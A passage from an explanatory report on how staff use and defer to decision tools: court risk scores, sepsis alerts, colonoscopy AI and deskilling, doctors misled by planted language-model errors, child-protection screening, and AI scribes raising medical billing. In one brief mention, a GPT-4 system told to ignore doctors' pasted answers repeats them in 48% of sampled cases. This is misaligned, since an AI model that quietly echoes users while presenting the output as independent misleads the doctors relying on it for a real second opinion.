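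Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders reduced the time they served overall, an even less expected result. The state allowed judges to impose longer sentences on people with high scores but did not recommend shorter ones for the rest. Sentences rose for high scorers but fell by more for low scorers. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically if they were lenient and the person later reoffended. Like Albright's account of Kentucky, this is a hypothesis about blame, though several Virginia judges did tell the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than needlessly locking someone up.

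### A tool that Pennsylvania judges did not look at

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk tool for sentencing in 2010, and the state's Sentencing Commission introduced one in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties about the tool, along with probation officers and commission staff. Only two judges said they regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Five judges called it "useless" or "worthless". One could not believe that the county had such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview.

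Fifteen judges is a small sample, and Pruss has campaigned against such technology. But judges who agree to discuss a risk tool probably know more about such tools than most of their colleagues, so use among all judges may have been even lower. The commission's own analysis also found no change in the decision the tool was supposed to influence.

That decision was whether to order a pre-sentence report, a background document about the defendant. The tool displayed "Additional Information" for people with low or high scores and "NA" for everyone else. The commission hoped that judges would order more reports when they saw "Additional Information", and that the reports would help them find candidates for alternatives to prison. Neither step worked. Some judges already ordered a report after every trial and others almost never did, depending partly on how useful their county's reports were,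 and none wanted to change. In many counties, including the two most populous, the reports mainly repeated what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant.

The commission had originally planned a more informative version, which showed judges the person's score and how it compared with other people's. It took out the most controversial parts in response to over 100 public submissions, which were overwhelmingly negative. Hannah Sassaman, a Philadelphia organiser who had opposed the tool, thought the final version would be much less damaging. It was also less useful, but the commission kept it because the law required some kind of tool.

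Many judges had never learned what the tool did. Several asked Pruss to show them where on the sentencing form the recommendation appeared. The commission had promised six months of training, but the pandemic began just as the tool was due to arrive. The usual ways of reaching judges were weak anyway. One judge was attending an online training session in the background while being interviewed.

Pruss argues that these organisational causes explain more than distrust of algorithms does, and the interviews support this. Most of the judges supported risk tools at some stage of a criminal case, though some objected to the idea, including one who said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Over half wanted different information when passing sentence, and one enthusiast for risk tools preferred a more detailed tool that the local probation department already used.

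Ignoring the tool may also have been the right decision for some defendants. A pre-sentence report could take 60 days or more, and a low-risk person might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to make anyone "sit 8 more weeks in jail because some computer program said so". Probation officers were relieved that the expected large increase in reports never came, since they would have had to write them without extra staff.

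Pruss concludes that such findings support abolishing risk tools, since they consume scarce resources without demonstrated benefits. This is hard to dispute for a tool that took a decade to produce and that judges did not read. The general claim needs more support, because Kentucky's recommendation changed bail decisions, at least for a while. A more modest lesson is that someone should have asked the judges beforehand whether they would use the tool. An outside review examined its accuracy and fairness before adoption, but its projections assumed that judges would follow it. A few interviews might have been enough to test that assumption, since Pruss was hearing the same answers by the third interview in the two large counties.

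### Public defenders who said they were interested

To estimate whether staff will use a tool, asking how they work is more useful than asking whether they would like it. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders (lawyers who represent people unable to pay for one) new software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in a test the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentences.

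Interviews suggested several reasons. The lawyers had established routines, doubted that the benefits would justify the effort of changing them, and held any new technology to a high standard. Some distrusted a prediction that left out facts they knew about the case. Others had ethical concerns about how the researchers had designed the algorithm.

The distrust is understandable, but it can lead to worse forecasts. A lawyer who knows that a client has just entered drug treatment has a good reason to adjust a forecast that omits it. Even without such facts, though, the software was more accurate than lawyers' unaided forecasts. A sensible lawyer would start from the software's number and adjust it, but this takes longer than relying on the software or their own judgment alone, and a busy lawyer may reasonably wonder what to do differently once the number is known.

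Other barriers arise before a lawyer can form an opinion of the output. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 practitioners across the United States and found that cost and office restrictions limited AI adoption. They argue that proposals to relieve overworked defenders with AI do not reflect how defenders work. Defenders with heavy caseloads have reason to want a time-saving tool but little time to learn it.

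### Nurses who got the alerts acted on

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, by contrast, assigned a person to make sure that somebody considered the output of a prediction tool. The hospital introduced the tool, Sepsis Watch, in its emergency department in 2018 to identify patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs quick treatment. *Repairing Innovation* (2020), by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, describes the tool's introduction.

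Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team monitored the patients whom the system flagged, looked at their records and phoned the doctor in the emergency department, so the hospital did not rely on doctors to notice another alert on a screen. The doctor decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis, and the nurse tracked what happened next.

These calls were delicate because the nurses worked elsewhere in the hospital, had usually not seen the patient, and were raising a possible diagnosis with a doctor who had. The nurses learned to read the patient's chart before calling so that they could answer questions, and to judge when and how to raise the subject without seeming to tell doctors how to do their jobs. Elish and Watkins call this repair work, which means mending the disruption that a new technology causes in the routines around it. Their study explains how the alerts came to influence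 care but does not measure whether fewer patients died.

If a hospital bought the same software without the nurses, the alerts might well go unanswered. The nurses' work is also easy to leave out of a budget, because to an outsider it looks like just a few phone calls.

### What to ask and record before launch

It is best to start by asking staff how they make decisions now, before anyone mentions the tool. In an interview guide, Pruss asked judges to describe how they had decided a case from the past week, including which facts mattered most and what information they had. The answers to such questions show whether the tool would arrive in time to influence the decision, and whether staff are willing to change that decision. Asking staff "Would you find a risk score helpful?" invites the polite enthusiasm that misled the researchers working with public defenders.

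Staff can then review several old cases with the tool's recommendation attached, and say when they would depart from it and what reason they would be willing to give in public. If most judges say they would release a 19-year-old with a high score, the institution has found a missing aim before launch and can decide whether to adopt it. The institution can also ask who would be blamed if a decision went wrong, what extra work the recommendation would create, and who would do that work.

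The next step is to run the tool on recent cases without showing staff its recommendations, then compare those recommendations with what staff decided. The comparison shows how much the tool would change decisions if staff always followed it, which allows a rough forecast. Suppose a county releases 40% of defendants and the tool would release 70%, a gap of 30 percentage points. Kentucky achieved a little over a fifth of the recommended change in its first two years. In Virginia, the shift against young defendants was about a quarter of what full compliance would have produced, and Pennsylvania saw no measurable change. If the county resembles these places, it should expect to release somewhere between 40% and 48% of defendants. Three court systems are too few for a confident forecast, and a tool with a dedicated team behind it, like Duke's, could do much better. But if the purchase makes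 sense only at a release rate of 65%, the county needs either a reason to think its judges will behave differently or another plan.

These comparisons should be broken down by court, ward or office, and by group of people affected. Kentucky's racial gap came largely from differences between courts, which would not have shown up in a single statewide figure.

Finally, the institution needs a log that is ready on the first day. For each case, it should record the recommendation, the decision, who made it, whether that person saw the recommendation beforehand, and the reason for any override. Staff who never open the tool will still agree with it by chance in many cases, and a log that doesn't record whether they saw the recommendation would count this as use. Reasons need some detail, because a phrase like "flight risk" can satisfy a rule without explaining the decision. Managers should agree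 in advance on both a high and a low override rate that would prompt a closer look, because staff who almost never override the tool may have stopped checking its recommendations.

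## Estimating how far staff will defer to the tool and lose skill

Staff may rarely override a tool because they have found its recommendations sound, or because of automation bias. If the cause is automation bias, they may accept a mistake that any attentive colleague would have caught.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that follow from automation bias. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it, and commission errors when they act on a recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. Complex tasks and time pressure seem to increase deference, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

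Their review of earlier research also suggests why so many judges ignored their risk scores. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where there is a fact to discover, such as a disease or a fault in a plant. They have mostly found the opposite, algorithm aversion, in tasks where a tool forecasts what people will do and even a good tool is often visibly wrong. An institution should therefore expect more deference to a tool that reads scans than to one that predicts reoffending, but only as a first guess, because these studies also covered different professions working under different rules.

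Staff who defer to the tool for long periods may also lose skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then rely on a person to take over when the automation fails. By then, that person has spent months watching a machine instead of doing the job. People are also bad at staying alert for rare events. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

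Hospitals that promise to keep a "human in the loop" also rely on people to review AI output. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health-care quality, warns that people do not always do this effectively and consistently.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for cancers and adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients tend to prevent more cancers, so clinics treat this share, the adenoma detection rate, as a measure of quality. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen while the doctor is looking.

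*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a trial at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021, which came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The paper compares colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those from AI-off days in the three months after. It leaves out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the launch, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

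Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors.

On days when doctors used the tool, they found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, which was also lower than before the tool was introduced. They may have lost skill, with the tool making up only part of the loss. But the rate would also have fallen on both kinds of day if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were more rushed.

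The doctors may have been hurrying. The number of colonoscopies rose by about three-quarters, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, although more of them were men, which would raise it. The rate fell furthest at the two centres where it had been highest, as it would if their earlier rates had been high by chance.

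Even if the tool did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average and still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so a few months of using the tool would hardly erode their skill. A loss of concentration fits better, and Budzyń and colleagues favour this explanation. They suggest that doctors who are used to prompts may become less motivated and less focused without them. Extra practice would do little for a doctor who still has the skill but has stopped paying full attention.

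van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, offered a more favourable reading. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may put more effort into other parts of the job, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

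### What later colonoscopy studies found

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

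| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

The Norwegian and Polish results are compatible, and Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegians had stopped using the tool, so any dip in their concentration could have passed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The tool had no measurable benefit for the experienced Norwegians, who may never have come to rely on it. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning over roughly two years could have hidden some loss of skill.

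*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion at a single Japanese centre that installed a tool in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection in the rooms without it did not decline over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the same journal, welcomed the result but noted that some of the researchers had developed the tool.

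*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out a more worrying pattern. Doctors found more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in the rooms without the tool. This may be because the tool distracts doctors by marking tiny growths that matter less. The researchers matched similar patients instead of assigning them at random, so other hospitals need to repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it. If the pattern is real, a hospital that tracked only its adenoma detection rate would not notice that its effective objective had shifted from preventing cancer towards finding small growths. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review, reports that no randomised trial has yet shown these tools to reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it.

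Evidence from the rest of medicine is even scarcer. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. A hospital planning a deployment should therefore treat a fall of several points in its doctors' unaided performance as possible but not expected, and should measure that performance before introducing the tool.

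### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

Deference can do harm long before anyone loses a skill. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers offered a randomly chosen half of the doctors the model's unaltered advice, and offered the other half advice they had altered to include errors on three of the six cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

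Doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those offered the flawed version scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

This is good evidence that doctors still defer to AI a lot after taking a course on it. It does not show that the course was useless, because every doctor had taken it. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point gap combines the harm done by bad advice with the benefit of good advice that the second group missed. The doctors with flawed advice may not have done worse than they would have alone. A hospital that runs its own version of the experiment should add a group without the tool.

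ChatGPT-4o is an old model, and current ones make fewer mistakes. That difference matters less here because the researchers planted the errors themselves and measured how well doctors checked. If Bainbridge was right, doctors who rarely see the model make a mistake will check it less carefully.

### Call screeners who did not simply obey

Child-protection workers have deferred to a tool less than these results might suggest. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline screeners decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have been able to consult the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of pieces of administrative data about a family into a score from 1 to 20. The tool is trained to estimate the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report (Allegheny County Department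 of Human Services, 2024). In the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, a second model predicted further reports about the child, and screeners saw the higher of the two scores. If the removal score was 18 or more, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report.

A software fault then created an accidental experiment. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed the wrong score for some families, though most errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners' decisions changed noticeably after the tool was introduced, but that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even if departing from it meant asking a supervisor.

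The screeners did not need to know about the fault to do this, because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's history themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in a summary of the research that the county's data systems still held the correct versions of the information the tool had miscalculated. In later interviews, Allegheny screeners said they weighed the score against the details of the call and circumstances the model could not take into account, though some felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often.

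Their discretion seems to have limited disparities. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that racial and socioeconomic disparities in screening decisions were about the same after adoption as before, and substantially smaller than if the algorithm had decided alone. In Kentucky, by contrast, the racial gap was wider than it would have been if judges had always followed the recommendations.

None of this establishes that children were safer. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides better evidence on that question, from a randomised trial at a US child-protection agency with a sample of 4,681. Workers choosing which reports to investigate could see an algorithm's output for some cases but not for others. When they had access, children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, according to the February 2026 version of the paper. Versions from 2025 put the fall at 29%, which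 is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figure. Admissions related to maltreatment fell most among disadvantaged groups, and the agency placed fewer Black children under surveillance. Workers shifted investigations towards the children most likely to come to harm, though not mechanically.

So a tool can help even when staff often disagree with it. Allegheny's screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores, while many of the doctors in Pakistan accepted wrong diagnoses. This difference may be smaller than it seems, because many screeners still followed wrong scores. The form of the advice may matter too. A score of 17 comes without reasons, so a screener has to look for them elsewhere, whereas a language model gives a fluent explanation with its mistaken diagnosis. Nobody has tested this by giving the same staff the same wrong answer in both forms, which an institution could do cheaply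 with old cases.

### When lost skill outweighs the benefit

Suppose a doctor finds 80% of cases before adoption and 90% with the tool, but only 70% unaided after losing practice. If the tool is unavailable in a share q of cases, the doctor finds

90 × (1 − q) + 70 × q = 90 − 20q

per cent of them. This is better than the original 80% unless q exceeds one half. If the tool is down for 2% of cases, detection is 89.6%, so the hospital keeps nearly all of the gain. More generally, if b is detection before adoption, w is detection with the tool and u is unaided detection afterwards, the hospital breaks even when

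q = (w − b) / (w − u)

On these numbers, skill loss is a poor argument against a reliable tool, but different inputs can change that conclusion. A trainee who has always worked with the tool might find only 50% of cases without it, which lowers the break-even point to 10/40, or a quarter. For a doctor who moves to a hospital without the tool, q is 1. Even when the average detection rate rises, patients who arrive during an outage are worse off, because their chance of detection falls from 80% to 70%.

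A malfunctioning tool can do more damage than one that is switched off, because the doctor has no reason to look harder. Suppose that after a faulty update the doctor still trusts the tool and finds only 40% of cases until somebody notices the fault. The hospital then loses its whole gain from the tool if such periods cover more than 10/50, or one-fifth, of cases. Reducing that share depends on finding the fault quickly, which is harder if staff have stopped checking.

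The example assumes that the tool more than makes up for the lost skill. If skill loss caused the entire fall in Poland, that assumption was false there, because detection with the tool (25.3%) was below the original rate (28.4%). The centres would then have been worse off even if the tool had always been available.

### Keeping staff able to disagree

An institution can ask staff to record their own judgement before they see the tool's. This gives managers a running measure of what staff can do unaided, but the evidence that it improves decisions is weak. In a randomised trial with 70 US doctors, researchers showed doctors the diagnosis of a customised GPT-4 system either before or after they made their own (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing its diagnosis and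 85% when they saw its diagnosis first. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. The researchers did not plant errors in the system's diagnoses, so they could not tell whether answering first helps doctors reject bad advice, which is the main reason for asking them to do it.

In the study, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The model was told to disregard those answers, but in a sample of these cases its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. A hospital that wants a real second opinion should therefore withhold the doctor's answer until the model has produced its own.

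The usual proposal for preserving skill is to practise without the tool. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. There is a strong case for separate audits, because a single combined figure could rise while unaided performance fell. The evidence for AI-off periods is mixed. The doctors in Japan maintained their detection rate at a centre where half of the rooms had no tool, but the Polish doctors' rate fell even though they also worked without AI on some days.

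Practising without the tool on real patients also lowers detection in those cases. Continuing the example, suppose the doctor works without the tool in a share p of cases, and this keeps unaided detection at 80%. Overall detection is then 90 − 10(p + q), compared with 90 − 20q without practice, so practice raises detection only if p is smaller than q. With outages in 2% of cases (q) and practice in 10% (p), the doctor would find 88.8% of cases instead of 89.6%. Practising on simulations or old cases avoids this loss. So does letting the doctor finish an unaided reading and then run the tool as a check, which is easy with a stored scan but in a colonoscopy would mean examining the bowel twice.

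Managers can also plant test cases, in which they know the right answer and the tool's recommendation is deliberately wrong. The experiment in Pakistan is evidence that such cases can measure deference, but not that regular testing reduces it. Old cases are again the safest to use, because a planted error in a live case could reach a patient. An institution can run the test before launch and repeat it later to see whether staff are catching fewer errors.

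Warnings about particular cases have better evidence behind them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained to use AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice, both derived from the judgements of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method fails if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, because the light will then be green and the doctor will have even less reason to check.

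## Checking whether money and targets will give the tool a new purpose

Even if staff check a tool carefully and keep their skills, their employer may start using it for something else. Institutions usually pay for software every year, so managers must keep justifying the expense, and they tend to point to whichever benefit is easiest to count. The tool's purpose can change as a result without anyone announcing it. AI medical scribes, which US hospitals adopted to reduce doctors' paperwork, are a useful recent example because some of their effects show up in bills.

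### How a conversation becomes a bill

A scribe records the consultation through a phone or a microphone in the room. Software turns the speech into text, and a language model drafts a note from it under the usual headings, such as symptoms, diagnosis and plan. The doctor then corrects the note and signs it. Some products also suggest billing codes.

American doctors bill most office visits at a level from 1 to 5, and insurers pay more for higher levels. Since 2021 the level has depended on either the time spent or the complexity of the medical decisions, and the note is the doctor's evidence for both. If a patient with well-controlled high blood pressure comes for a check-up and the doctor renews a prescription, the visit would usually be Level 3. If the doctor also reviews the patient's stable diabetes, it can qualify as Level 4, because the doctor has managed two chronic conditions. A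 tired doctor who writes down only the blood pressure collects the Level 3 fee. An AI scribe will probably include the diabetes in the note because the doctor and patient talked about it.

A clinic therefore earns more from a fuller note where insurers pay for each service separately, as they still mostly do in the United States. A clinic paid a fixed yearly sum per patient would gain nothing from it, unless the sum depended on how sick its records showed the patients to be. Insurers commonly pay one amount for a whole hospital stay, but that amount can rise if the record includes a secondary diagnosis, such as anaemia after bowel surgery.

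### From less paperwork to more revenue

Hospitals had good reason to want less paperwork. According to *Beyond Time Saved* (2026), a proposal for evaluating scribes more thoroughly, US doctors spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour with patients, and burnout costs an estimated $4.6 billion a year through staff turnover and reduced hours.

Scribes seem to help with burnout. In research cited in Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, the share of 263 clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The time savings are less impressive. A review of 23 studies pooled results from 14 and found a moderate reduction in documentation work, but the studies varied widely and were generally of low quality. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation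 time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a later study in which doctors wrote longer notes in slightly less time. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, puts the saving at only about two hours per doctor per year. If that is right, doctors who feel better with a scribe must mostly be responding to something other than shorter hours, such as not having to type while a patient is talking.

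Meanwhile, hospital executives began asking for AI scribes that raise revenue. In *Everyone agrees AI scribes are increasing health care costs* (Trang, 2026), Mac Boyter of KLAS, a firm that researches health-care software, recalled that one hospital's chief medical information officer described scribes in 2023 as "magic" that brought joy back to medicine. She now tells him that she needs them to provide "coding uplift", meaning higher payments for visits. Boyter hears similar demands from finance chiefs. Vendors' marketing has changed as well. *Policy brief* (2025) quotes a July 2025 funding announcement in which the scribe company Ambience Healthcare promoted its product's effect on "revenue-cycle performance".

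This looks like repurposing, though Tinglong Dai, a business professor at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that the higher bills were an accident. He told Trang that hospitals have to recoup the cost of the software, so the scribes may be working as intended. In that case, the stated objective was incomplete from the start. But a hospital that will renew its contract only if revenue rises has made revenue part of the tool's effective objective, whatever it originally intended. Nobody has counted how many hospitals set this condition.

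### How much more doctors bill

The most careful estimate comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), 698 of whom adopted a scribe. The data covered nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. The researchers measured billing in relative value units, the points that Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, assigns to each service.

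Adopters billed 1.81 more units per week than non-adopters, an increase of 5.8%, according to UCSF's summary. At Medicare's 2025 rate of roughly $32.35 per unit, that comes to about $3,044 per doctor over 52 weeks. Adopters also saw 2.8% more patients, so they billed about 2.9% more units per visit (1.058 / 1.028 ≈ 1.029). Roughly half of the gain therefore came from seeing more patients and half from billing more for each one. The higher billing per patient could reflect extra services, more complex visits or fuller coding, and the researchers could not tell which.

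Insurers denied the same proportion of claims from both groups. This suggests the notes met insurers' rules, but it doesn't show that the codes were right, because a fuller note makes almost any code easier to defend. The adopters were also volunteers at a single institution, which gains from the extra revenue.

Other estimates are much higher.

| Source of the estimate | Extra revenue per clinician per month |
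|---|---|
| UCSF, compared with non-adopters and valued at Medicare rates | about $254 |
| FMOL Health, a Louisiana hospital group that uses a scribe made by the company Suki | $862 |
| One hospital system in a KLAS report on Suki | $1,004 |
| Suki's own claim | $1,688 |

Commercial insurers generally pay more than Medicare, which may explain part of the gap, and patient volume may explain more. KLAS found that FMOL's clinicians saw 22% more patients after they started using Suki, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. Clinicians whose discussions appear in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (2026) said that scribes did not make it easier to see more patients, and valued them partly for capturing the wording that insurers require.

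Suki sells scribes to hospitals that want revenue, so it has an interest in a high estimate. PHTI took the $1,004 figure from the KLAS report on Suki and used it as evidence that scribes raise costs. The same figure appears in PHTI's October 2026 report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*, which Pennic (2026) summarises in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*. The figure had been used as evidence that scribes pay for themselves, and either way it describes just one hospital system.

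The October report argues more broadly that AI could extend care to patients who get too little, but that administrative AI will raise spending as long as insurers pay for each service separately. PHTI neither sells scribes nor pays claims, though it does campaign for cheaper care. Its view changed as evidence came in. PHTI's earlier statement, *Expert taskforce explores potential for AI-enabled technologies*, reported that early adopters thought scribes probably reduced burnout, but that the financial effect was unclear. After a private meeting in January 2026, PHTI's director told Trang that investors, insurers and hospitals all accepted that scribes were increasing billing. Agreement between opponents is more persuasive than what either side tells the public, but it shows only that billing is rising, not by how much.

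### Did doctors previously write down too little?

Hospitals and vendors argue instead that bills are higher because doctors used to be underpaid for work they did not record. Bobby DuPre, a chief medical information officer at FMOL, told Trang that burnt-out doctors often write only the minimum needed to send a bill, usually at Level 3, even when the visit was complex enough for Level 4 or 5. Vendors make the same case in LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026). Hospitals and vendors both have something to gain if insurers believe this explanation, but it could still be true.

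Trilliant Health, a company that sells health-care data, also favours this explanation. It examined claims from six large health systems that had announced they were adopting scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by about 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients. It rose more for new patients, from 60.5% to 80.0% at one system.

The study is poor evidence about scribes either way. It had no comparison group, it began years before most of these products spread, and the billing rules changed partway through. Trilliant's earlier research found a similar rise across all US physician offices, where the share of existing patients' visits billed at Level 4 alone grew from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. Trilliant also argues that fraud on this scale would require something close to a conspiracy among unrelated health systems. That counts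 against deliberate fraud, but systems under the same payment rules could all drift towards generous coding without coordinating.

Insurers have produced the largest estimates. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose member insurers cover more than 100 million people, estimated that more intensive billing added $942 million to its members' costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, Reuters). That is at most about $9 per insured person over the two years. The analysis covers only patients admitted to hospital and includes tools that search existing records for billable conditions, so it is not an estimate of what scribes cost.

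The figure also includes increases that AI may not have caused. Luke Chalker, a BCBSA executive, conceded that several factors contribute to more intensive billing, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), which summarises CNBC's reporting. BCBSA's earlier brief, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, attributed only about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member to coding of any kind.

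BCBSA's main argument is that diagnoses rose without a matching rise in treatment. For example, hospitals recorded more anaemia among patients who had major bowel surgery but did not give them more blood transfusions. The association concludes that AI is finding more billable conditions and that patients are not sicker. This may well be true, but the evidence doesn't distinguish overcoding from earlier under-recording. If doctors had always treated these patients properly but failed to write down the anaemia, better records would also produce more diagnoses and no more transfusions. Mild anaemia also often needs no transfusion.

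The American Hospital Association, whose members receive the money, replies in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that hospital patients really are sicker. It cites a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill a hospital's patients are. But hospitals calculate this index from the diagnoses they bill, so overcoding would raise it too. The association is more convincing when it says that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals and that changes in coding rules have altered billing.

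A hospital could test the two explanations by recording visits with and without AI-drafted notes and asking independent coders to assign a billing level to each from the recording alone. Suppose the coders assign Level 4 or 5 to 60 of 100 visits in each group. If doctors billed 50 at those levels without the scribe and 60 with it, the scribe corrected underbilling. If they billed 70 with it, the hospital went from underbilling to overbilling. Trilliant points out that the recordings make such an audit possible, but unfortunately neither hospitals nor insurers have published one.

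Until they do, a mix of the two explanations seems most likely. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but that some "clinically just don't really matter". Even accurate notes would raise spending, because insurers and hospitals set today's prices when doctors' notes were less detailed.

### How insurers respond

Insurers have started to pay less for visits they suspect were overcoded. Many use software to find doctors who bill unusually often at Levels 4 and 5, then pay for those visits one level lower. Cigna, a large insurer, told Trang that the average difference is $50 per visit. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often do this without reading the medical record, which forces hospitals into costly appeals. According to PHTI, several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after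 objections from doctors and regulators, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict the practice.

Trang's economists expect insurers to eventually cut their rates for everyone. Suppose two clinics treat similar patients, and an insurer pays $100 for a Level 3 visit and $150 for Level 4. Each clinic bills half its visits at each level, so it receives an average of $125 per visit. The first clinic then adopts a scribe and bills 60% of visits at Level 4, which raises its average to $130. To bring its overall average back to $125, the insurer cuts all rates by about 2%. The first clinic now receives about $127.45 per visit and the second about $122.55.

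The second clinic has lost money without changing anything, so it has a reason to buy a scribe too. If it does, and the insurer cuts rates again, both clinics return to $125 but now have to pay for the software. Clinics that cannot afford it continue to earn less. PHTI notes that hospitals without such tools are disproportionately small, rural and independent.

The example assumes that the scribe changes nothing except the codes. DuPre would object, because after he began using a scribe, a patient he had treated for 15 years told him he had never seemed so engaged. If scribes improve care, they may be worth buying even when the extra revenue disappears. But the hospital should defend the purchase on the grounds of better care and check whether patients in general agree.

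Dai raises the more serious possibility that a change in paperwork could lead to a change in patients' care. If insurers demand proof of treatment before they accept a diagnosis, doctors might start giving unnecessary treatment to justify the bill.

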